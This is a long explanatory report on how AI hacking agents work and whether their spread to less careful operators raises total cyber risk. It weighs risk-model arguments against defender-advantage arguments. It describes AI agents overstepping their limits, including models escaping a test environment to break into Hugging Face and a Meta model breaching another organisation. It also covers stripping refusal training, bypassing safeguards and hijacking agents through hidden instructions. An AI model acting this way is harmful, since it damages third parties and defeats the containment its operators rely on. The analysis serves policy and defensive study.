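# The spread of AI hacking agents to less secure operators and its effect on cyber risk

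## How AI hacking agents work and who runs them

An AI hacking agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out steps of a cyberattack by itself. It runs a command, reads the output and moves to the next step, for many hours if necessary. A chatbot can explain a security flaw, but a person has to run the commands. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) recounts that researchers first used language models to suggest moves to a human tester, and only later let them work through an intrusion alone.

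A few leading AI laboratories built the first agents able to break into whole computer networks. Criminals, small companies, professional testers and hobbyists now run such agents too, on models they rent or download. Some of these operators intend harm, while others do not but isolate and monitor their agents poorly. This raises the questions of how quickly the capability spreads and whether its spread increases the total harm from cyberattacks. Even a very fast spread would not necessarily increase total harm, because defenders can use the same models.

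### The model and the harness

The language model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest, which includes providing tools and memory and dividing up the work. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model responds with some reasoning and a proposed action, usually a computer command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. This cycle, which *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) calls a thought-action-observation loop, repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

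A harness can be very small. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents one of 630 lines of code for research on penetration testing, which is breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weak points. A planner keeps a running list of tasks and picks the next one. An executor carries out that task, command by command, and returns a summary. The harness then discards the executor's memory, because hours of raw command output would fill the context window, the limit on how much text a model can process at once, and make every further step more expensive.

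Happe and Cito ran this harness against a public practice network of five Windows servers, which they liken to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company. They tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, five times each. Each model took over all three of the network's domains (groups of machines and accounts under one administration) in three of its five runs. Gemini 3 Flash cost an average of $1.75 an hour and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $21.35. The agent started with control of one machine inside the network, so the experiment did not measure how often an agent would get in from outside.

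Happe and Cito attribute the offensive ability to the models rather than to their own code, and they observe that researchers have replaced elaborate harnesses with simpler ones as models improved. If they are right, anyone who has a strong model already has most of the agent. This is less true of weaker models, which still do better with more structure around them.

An operator can also put controls in the harness. Every action passes through it, so it can log each command, hold some for human approval and block others. Happe and Cito kept the agent's code and logs on a different machine from the one that executes its commands, so the agent cannot rewrite its own logs, and the target network can stay off the internet while the harness connects to a model in the cloud. This is an example of isolation, which means setting technical limits on which systems and networks an agent can reach. An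 operator has to set up these limits, and an agent will work well without them.

### Intrusions, flaws and patches

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists the stages of a penetration test as reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability identification, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. The intruder finds out what an organisation has connected to the internet, checks which systems respond, looks for a weakness and uses it to get in. The intruder then gains further permissions and moves to other machines until the goal is within reach. At the end, an authorised tester writes a report, while a criminal copies the files, or locks them and demands money. Security companies had automated parts of this process before language models existed, but their tools followed fixed rules under human supervision, whereas an agent can change its plan when a step fails.

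The weakness may be as simple as a password left in a public file. It may also be a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain access or control. Building an exploit may still take considerable work after the flaw is found.

A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. No patch, or corrected version, exists for it, so even careful customers are exposed. Once the maker learns of the flaw and releases a patch, attackers can study the patch to work out what it fixed, then target customers who have not installed it. The time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it is called the patch gap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in 2025 that AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better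 at exploiting known flaws by 2027, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations in May 2026 to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install as AI tools reveal old flaws in quick succession.

### How testers measure the capability

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to retrieve and submit a hidden string of text, the flag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses 285 difficult puzzles of this sort. It also runs ExploitBench, a test based on 41 real flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit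 it can. ExploitBench therefore measures something close to an attack within the patch gap, rather than the discovery of zero-days.

Neither test shows whether an agent can sustain a whole attack, so evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to chain many steps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

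AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

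Almost anyone could afford that sum, but the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no real users, no cloud services, and no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. Zorz also reports that a mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems directly, although the designers had intended them to break into the outer systems first. The result is strong evidence that an agent can find its own way through a hardened network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that it could do so with a competent security team on duty.

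### What survives when weights are public

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or approved partners. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and then run and modify the model on their own machines. The difference matters because most safeguards against misuse are part of the service, not the model.

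A developer that controls access to a model can filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious use, ban accounts, fix weak safeguards, and withdraw the model. AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently gives up these options. The published model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but a user with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

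At least one company that publishes such models agrees. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. The framework states that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, and that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a small number of harmful examples can undo that training.

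Often this isn't necessary. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated bad purpose. Legitimate testers also build exploits, so they and attackers can make the same request. When another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the evaluators asked again a few times.

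One proposed remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, though they concede that a filtered model can still use information it is given later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that durability. It attributes the apparent resistance to tampering in one prominent set of experiments to the mathematical form in which the researchers had represented the model, and reproduces that resistance with few resources and no filtering. Filtering also looks doubtful for hacking because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

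The largest models with public weights need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to concentrate among well-resourced actors. They sort users into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like a model developer's. They also describe how a single professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without knowing how to make it.

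### Three kinds of operator

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and decides its task, network access and supervision. Operators have different goals, and "poor security" means something different for each of them.

Hostile operators intend to attack, so they look for agents that lack safeguards. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers were using software written for red teaming (mock attacks by invitation). They ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or through illegal resellers of model access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Anyone who buys stolen access to a closed model can use it without waiting for an open-weight equivalent. The developer's filters may still apply, but a ban would hit someone else's account. In such a case, the customer who lost the credentials or the developer who failed to notice had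 poor security.

Authorised testers have permission to attack particular systems. They may have good reason to switch safeguards off, since a model that refuses to attack is useless for the job. But they can fail to isolate the model properly. In one of several laboratory incidents in the summer of 2026, a Meta model breached another organisation's systems during a test after a misconfiguration gave it internet access, according to Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*. Meta is among the richest companies in the world, so a "less secure" operator is not necessarily small or poor. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these laboratory incidents, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

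The largest group of operators is probably the least aware of the problem. They run capable agents for other work, such as maintaining software or answering customers' email. The models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose, so a company that buys one to tidy up its databases also gets its hacking ability. The usual failings among these operators are weak monitoring and giving agents too much access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that guidance from the NCSC and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warns of both, and adds that agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

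Attackers can also hijack an agent run by an operator of this kind. They hide instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document, and an agent that reads the text may carry them out. CAISI tests models for such hijacking.

### Two routes to harm

Deliberate misuse is the familiar way for these agents to cause harm. Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model whose refusals someone else has already removed, gives it the web addresses of 400 dental practices and leaves it running overnight. By morning, the agent has found eleven practices that had not installed last month's patch and has copied patient records from four of them.

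The other route is loss of containment, in which an agent acts on systems its operator did not intend it to reach. Suppose a small software firm asks an agent to test a copy of its billing system, and the copy still contains a working password for a supplier's server. The firm has told the agent to get as far as it can, so the agent uses the password and saves the supplier's customer list to a log file before anyone at the firm checks.

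A safeguard against one route may not work against the other. A filter for malicious requests would find none in the software firm's instructions, and no isolation rule will stop a fraudster who wants the agent to reach as far as possible. Wider access may also affect the two routes differently. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does. That may be right about how the models behave, but containment also depends on the operator, and wider access brings in more operators, some of them careless.

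### Measuring spread and harm

The diffusion lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. It only partly measures how fast the capability spreads, because some attackers can use stolen access instead of waiting for an open-weight model, and others can lack the hardware or skill to run one long after its weights are public.

Aggregate cyber risk is the expected total harm from cyberattacks across all operators and targets, after defences have responded. It is hard to measure, and a count of attacks is a poor substitute because ten thousand attempts on patched servers may do less damage than one success against a hospital. Defenders can also respond on a large scale. At the start of November 2026, NCSC head Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a very widely used operating system, had patched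 more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, however, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

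## The case that wider spread raises total cyber risk

Six agency heads from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, made a broad version of this case on 22 June 2026. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), they wrote that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They asked company leaders to connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, deal with software its makers no longer support, review who can log in to what, and rehearse for breaches. They wrote that AI also gives defenders powerful tools, but they expect it to improve defence "over time", whereas they describe the faster attacks as already happening.

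The statement covers AI in general and does not mention open-weight models. AISI addressed them a few weeks later, when it wrote that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also listed benefits of open weights, including private hosting, low cost and some kinds of safety research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly writes in a July 2026 post for the company that he thinks open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, wherever they come from, because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He ranks the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that have serious alignment problems, as a secondary concern. He worries most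 about authoritarian governments building stronger AI than the United States, a danger he thinks does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

By September, Anthropic's researchers believed the danger was already present. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the weak safeguards on Z.ai's newest model significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that defenders can use the model too.

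OpenAI made a version of this argument after an accident in July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, "including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities", and that others may deliberately use such capabilities to attack. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the incident as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months.

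Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, so they stand to gain from doubts about open ones. Amodei's post acknowledges that some people have accused Anthropic of this motive. AISI, which sells no models, agrees with the two companies about irreversibility.

### Six premises

None of these statements sets out the whole argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. **More operators.** As capable models become cheaper and easier to get, more people and organisations run agents that can hack.
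2. **Lower cost per attempt.** Each attack costs less, so an operator with a given budget can attempt more of them.
3. **Fewer safeguards.** A growing share of agents run on models without effective filters, monitoring or account bans.
4. **Weaker isolation.** Many of the new operators contain their agents less well than a leading laboratory would.
5. **No recall.** Nobody can withdraw weights once people have downloaded them.
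6. **Slow patching.** Many targets stay exposed to a flaw for longer than attackers need to exploit it.

The conclusion is that total expected harm rises.

The claim about more operators rests mainly on price and convenience. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 rivalled the agentic abilities of leading American models at roughly half the running cost, and that the barrier to entry for malicious hackers was falling. Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a privately run agent that helps with many tasks could change it more than a tool that excels at one. An attacker could manage a team of agents through a break-in, checking on them now and then.

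The cost of running hacking agents has fallen a long way. At list prices, AISI estimated that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model also got less far, so the difference in price overstates the saving. Cost per successful attack is a better measure, and *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) gives figures from a real campaign. Starting on 25 September 2026, a hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies for roughly $5,000 in model use, or about $50 a breach. At that price, businesses too small to be worth a human hacker's time may become worth attacking.

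Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Yet the attacker in the September campaign used Anthropic's Claude Code as well as DeepSeek's models. The safeguards on Claude, a closed model, may well have slowed the attacker, but they did not prevent its use in the campaign. The difference between open and closed models is therefore probably smaller in practice than Anthropic's tests of its competitor suggest.

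If OpenAI, with its own security staff, could not contain its agents, a small firm running a comparable model would presumably do worse at isolating its own. How an operator sets up an agent can also matter enormously. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during a test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. The choice of model may matter too. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. But the OpenAI agents behind the incident ran with reduced safeguards and used an extraordinary amount of computation on tasks that were sometimes impossible, and few small firms would run agents that way.

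The inability to recall a published model matters more when its targets are patched slowly. AISI put the diffusion lag at four to seven months in July 2026, and describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have equivalents without the same safeguards. Anthropic used its lead this way by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But those vulnerabilities remain exploitable until fixes are installed. If a hospital takes nine months to install a fix and attackers get a capable open-weight model after five, the hospital is exposed for four months. The Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles, and unsupported systems, which may never get a fix. A published model does not improve by itself, so it should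 become less dangerous as its targets are patched, but it remains just as dangerous to systems that nobody patches.

### Adding up the harm

A simple formula shows how the premises combine:

**H = Σ (nᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ × dᵢ)**

H is the expected harm in a year, and Σ means "add up over all operators". For each operator i, n is the number of agent runs in the year, a is the chance that a run attacks a real system without permission, s is the chance that such an attack succeeds, and d is the average damage when it does. The values of s and d already include the effects of what defenders do.

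New operators add terms to the sum for total risk. n rises because attempts are cheaper and there are no filters or bans to stop an attacker's runs. Weak isolation raises a for operators who mean no harm, and slow patching keeps s high. Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are released, so the added terms remain in the sum in later years.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar but much more detailed model. It multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack to get expected yearly economic damage. The model covers only deliberate misuse, so it has no counterpart to *a*, which the formula needs to count accidents.

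The table applies the formula to three situations. **All the numbers are invented.** "Others" are operators who have no wish to attack anyone.

| Situation | Operators | Runs each | Chance a run attacks a real system | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before spread: hostile | 20 | 100 | certain | 2% | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Before spread: others | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
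| After spread: hostile | 100 | 100 | certain | 2% | $50,000 | $10,000,000 |
| After spread: others | 50,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| After spread, better defence: hostile | 100 | 100 | certain | 0.5% | $35,000 | $1,750,000 |
| After spread, better defence: others | 50,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | $35,000 | $87,500 |

Spread raises total harm from about $2 million to $10.5 million, even though operators become more benign on average. The share who mean no harm rises from 98% to 99.8%, and the expected harm per operator falls from about $1,960 to about $210. Because total harm can rise while the harmless share grows, the fact that nearly everyone who downloads these models is harmless does not rebut the risk argument.

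In this example, accidents cause less than 5% of the harm after the agents spread, but that share depends heavily on the invented escape rate. If the new operators' agents escaped a hundred times as often as the careful operators' agents, rather than ten times, accidents would add $5 million instead of $500,000.

With better defence, the total drops to about $1.84 million, slightly less than before the spread. Attackers still make five times as many attempts, and about 52 succeed each year, up from 40, but each success does less damage.

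The formula treats operators as independent, but two attackers may rob the same victim, and a flaw that many people exploit gets noticed and fixed sooner. These effects would make the hundredth attacker less harmful than the first. However, a wave of simultaneous attacks could make each attack more harmful by overwhelming the people who respond.

The formula also gives a level of harm, but the argument is about a change in harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to estimate marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to what people could already do. A gang that replaces its old methods with an agent adds only the difference in harm between the two. Zhang notes that these comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

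### What the argument cannot do without

Five of the six premises are empirical. The other, that published weights cannot be recalled, follows almost directly from what publishing them means, though how much it matters is also an empirical question.

The argument can hold without several of its premises. The total in the invented example would still rise to about $10 million without weaker isolation. The premise about safeguards isn't needed if enough attackers can rent or steal access to closed models, since the capability would then spread anyway. The number of operators could also stay the same if each ran more attacks.

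The argument does require both that spread causes attacks on real systems that would not otherwise have happened and that defences do not improve enough to offset them. In the example, attacks on real systems increase a little more than fivefold. Each attack initially does $1,000 of expected damage (2% of $50,000), so defenders would have to reduce that to below about $190 to prevent a rise in total expected damage. Slow patching is the main reason to think they will fail, so it is the most important of the six premises.

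Zhang argues more generally that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in. Zhang adds that defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. In early polling that Zhang cites, many experts thought the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. This asymmetry grows when attacks are easy to repeat. If each run against a target had an independent 2% chance of success, a hundred runs would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. Real runs are not independent, because a network with no flaw that the agent can find will probably withstand the hundredth run as well as the first. The asymmetry is therefore strongest against targets that are hard to attack but have flaws the agent can find, and much weaker against well-maintained ones.

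The best quantitative support, though tentative, comes from Murray and colleagues, who modelled nine kinds of attack and found that the AI systems of 2025 raised expected harm in seven. No single factor dominated, as AI increased the number of attackers and attempts in some scenarios and the success rate or damage in others. In the model, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, which counts against the view that the harm will come mainly from newcomers.

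These results are structured guesses, not measurements. Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario, and Murray and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Some of that difference is expected because a probability cannot exceed one. Still, expert judgement gives the least guidance on the quantities that the spread of agents would change most directly. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

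In a post for Anthropic, Amodei writes that broad access is "at least as likely" to favour attackers as defenders, and that testing should settle the matter. The post's main example comes from biology, where a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Software makers can ship a fix in hours, so the example applies poorly to hacking, except on systems where nobody installs the fix.

### Shared fears, different remedies

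People who accept most of this argument disagree about what to do about it. In July 2026, US officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, responded with an open letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. A month later, OpenAI predicted that open models would soon match the capabilities behind its own break-in.

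Anthropic does not want a ban either. Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for safety before release, and concedes that this would work only if the requirement were global and included China. The July post also calls for tighter controls on chip sales and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. Forlini lists Amodei among those who think governments may need to restrict the distribution and use of open models. That goes further than the post, although a testing requirement would restrict distribution if a failed test could block a release.

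OpenAI wants defenders to act quickly. Brockman expected one forthcoming open-weight release to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and responded with ten steps for defenders, such as giving security teams their own agents and clearing backlogs of known flaws. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders if they act quickly enough. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, and urges a surge in defence.

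Writing in Lawfare in June 2026, Tom Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wanted governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and private systems. On this view, governments should give up on restriction because released models can't be recalled, and the dangerous ones are already out or soon will be. AISI treats the impossibility of recall as a reason for care before each new release. Both can be right about different models, because no rule can retrieve GLM-5.2 but a developer can still decide whether to publish a stronger successor.

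## The cases that wider spread helps defenders or changes little

Some people would welcome the stronger successor because they think it would help defenders more than attackers. In terms of the formula for total harm, they expect wider access to reduce the success rate and the damage per attack by more than it increases the number of attacks. Others think its release would matter little because attackers can already do most of what it would allow. They expect any single release to leave total harm roughly unchanged.

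The same people often argue both that wider spread helps defenders and that it changes little, but a model that adds nothing to what attackers can do seems unlikely to add much for defenders. One way to reconcile the two arguments is to say that restrictions bind only the law-abiding, since criminals steal access or strip out safeguards while a hospital's security team has to accept a model's refusal. Much of the case for broad access depends on this claim.

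### Numbers, ownership and motive

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, lists defenders' advantages. They far outnumber attackers, own far more of the chips that run AI models, and control the software and networks under attack. A software company can have a model search a program for flaws before any attacker sees it. According to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe started the team at Meta that measured the hacking abilities of frontier models.

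Control is probably the most important of these advantages. An attacker can exploit a flaw only until someone fixes it, whereas the maker can remove it for every customer who installs the update. The maker can also show the model the source code, while an outsider often has only the finished program. But secrecy protects that code less than it used to. *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Hugging Face, 2026) points out that AI tools are getting better at working out how finished programs work, and that no one maintains much of the old closed code. It concludes that many people should share the work of finding flaws and distributing fixes. This is an argument for open source code more than for open weights, since volunteers can repair an open project with a closed model if the model's developer lets them use it.

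Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain. Saxe argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, so a better tool adds little, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt one quickly. Saxe also notes that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. Saxe made this argument on 1 July 2026, before the autumn's attacks, and it doesn't account for people who previously couldn't hack at all or for small targets that no skilled team would bother with.

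Saxe wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. As a separate matter, and mainly for geopolitical reasons, Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. Saxe concedes that such models can give attackers more capability "in the shadows", but considers it far more dangerous for democratic countries to let Chinese-controlled models run commands on their servers.

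### Models that will handle an attack

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues for open models in particular. His company used one to investigate the July break-in after commercial services refused to process the attacker's commands. He says that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that open source is the fastest way to give defenders the same capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

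Delangue developed the argument in a television interview on 2 August, recorded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He said the danger arises when very powerful systems face very weak defences, and that open models remove this imbalance because any defender can download and adapt them. He also argued that keeping models closed does not prevent harm, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI. He wants companies to be required to disclose attacks by their agents, along with a record of what the engineers asked for and what the agents did.

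His point about refusals is the best supported, but it shows only that defenders need a model that will process attack material. A developer could meet that need by vetting security teams and lifting the filters for them. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that American developers limit their most capable models to a few hundred approved organisations, and that no one can know in advance which organisations will be attacked next. Victims can run an open-weight model on their own machines without approval, so the attack logs and any stolen passwords in them stay there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident, but adds that the company's experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

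Delangue's point about closed doors is weaker than he suggests. The July accident shows that a laboratory can do harm with a model it has not published, but publishing the model could still cause further harm. Access to the same tools also doesn't guarantee the same results, since a clinic with no security staff gets little from a model it could download.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has an interest in the outcome, as Anthropic and OpenAI do on the opposing side. Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, calls the incident a clear example of open models making defence easier and accuses closed developers of lobbying to hold back their competitors. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, also sees self-interest among advocates of openness, including Nvidia and Hugging Face.

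### Defenders who learn to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, start from the economics of crime. For more than a decade, they write, a shortage of skilled people protected most organisations. A tailored attack took an expert's time, so attackers either chose valuable targets or sent the same generic attack to everybody. Put as an inequality, a criminal will try a target when

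**p × v > c**

Here p is the chance of success, v is what a success would earn and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose an expert's time costs $5,000 per target and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expert can then expect to profit only from targets worth more than $50,000. An agent that costs $5 per target and succeeds once in a hundred attempts can expect to profit from any target worth more than $500, even though it is a tenth as likely to get in. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Zhuo and colleagues think agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers.

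They then argue that the usual safeguards fail against someone who controls the model. Removing exploits from the training data leaves the model with its general ability to reason about code. Output filters look for visible harm, but an attack can consist of steps that each look innocent. Access controls stop working once a model leaks or somebody builds an equivalent.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must build their own attacking agents. A scanner can produce a long list of flaws, but an agent that tries to break in shows which of them an attacker could use. They argue that criminals may adopt agents even if the agents are unreliable, because early phishing kits, ready-made tools for stealing passwords, were unreliable too and still made money at scale.

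None of this is a case for open release. Zhuo and colleagues support defenders having the capability but favour strict limits on who else has it. They would grade attacking agents by ability and confine them to audited cyber ranges cut off from the internet. The agents' successful attacks would be used to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and the public would get those.

If fine-tuning easily reverses refusals, it might also turn a repair agent published under the plan into an attacking one, since the two need much the same knowledge. Part of the proposal is also out of date. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues called agents trained to discover zero-days "underexplored". Within months, defenders were finding thousands of flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Defenders who want an attacking agent may now need permission to use one more than a research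 programme to build one.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, defended open-weight models throughout 2026 and then reconsidered in public. In an April post there, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called it "a total blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones could do. Lambert guessed that running a model as large as Claude Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips, at some $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. But Lambert allowed that hacking might be a red line above which publishing weights becomes "morally grey". In June, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) described open source as "safe, secure" and good for growth.

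The price of chips limits attackers less than the cost estimate suggests, because a hosting company can divide it among many customers. AISI estimated the cost of a long attack run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19.

In early autumn, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. Lambert thought incidents would have increased faster along existing trends, without a step change. By then, in Lambert's judgement, GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability threshold that Mythos represented, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence of change. Lambert added that people who warned of unprecedented harm from open weights had made a falsifiable prediction and looked likely to be wrong.

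A rush of critical flaws followed, which some people called Black October. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the most serious one to be in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. It let an attacker take control of any computer running a website on an unpatched version. The maintainers had planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the news got out more than six hours early.

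In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, dated 30 October, Lambert (2026) conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also admitted to being nervous and not a security expert, and regretted not giving more credit to the people in AI safety who had talked reasonably about a new era of instability.

But Lambert "largely" stood by the earlier post and did not concede that an open-weight Mythos would have been a disaster. Lambert argued that the chaos had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products, but granted that this could change. Lambert also stressed that turning a flaw into a crime takes much more work. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to set up such a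 page and get people to visit it. Lambert still saw open models as a source of balance.

October was a poor test of the claim about open weights because, according to Mowshowitz, researchers found the PHP flaws with a closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A month of apparent quiet is also weak evidence, since victims often discover break-ins late or don't disclose them. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, with cheap open models among the tools. That makes it hard to maintain that little has changed, although the rise is still closer to Lambert's acceleration than to the disaster others had feared.

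### Capability that has already spread

Particular models could matter less than people suppose even if defenders do not win. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published four days after the Five Eyes statement, Uren (2026) agreed with the agencies that AI was helping attackers but disputed that the newest models made the difference, arguing that ordinary hacking no longer required them.

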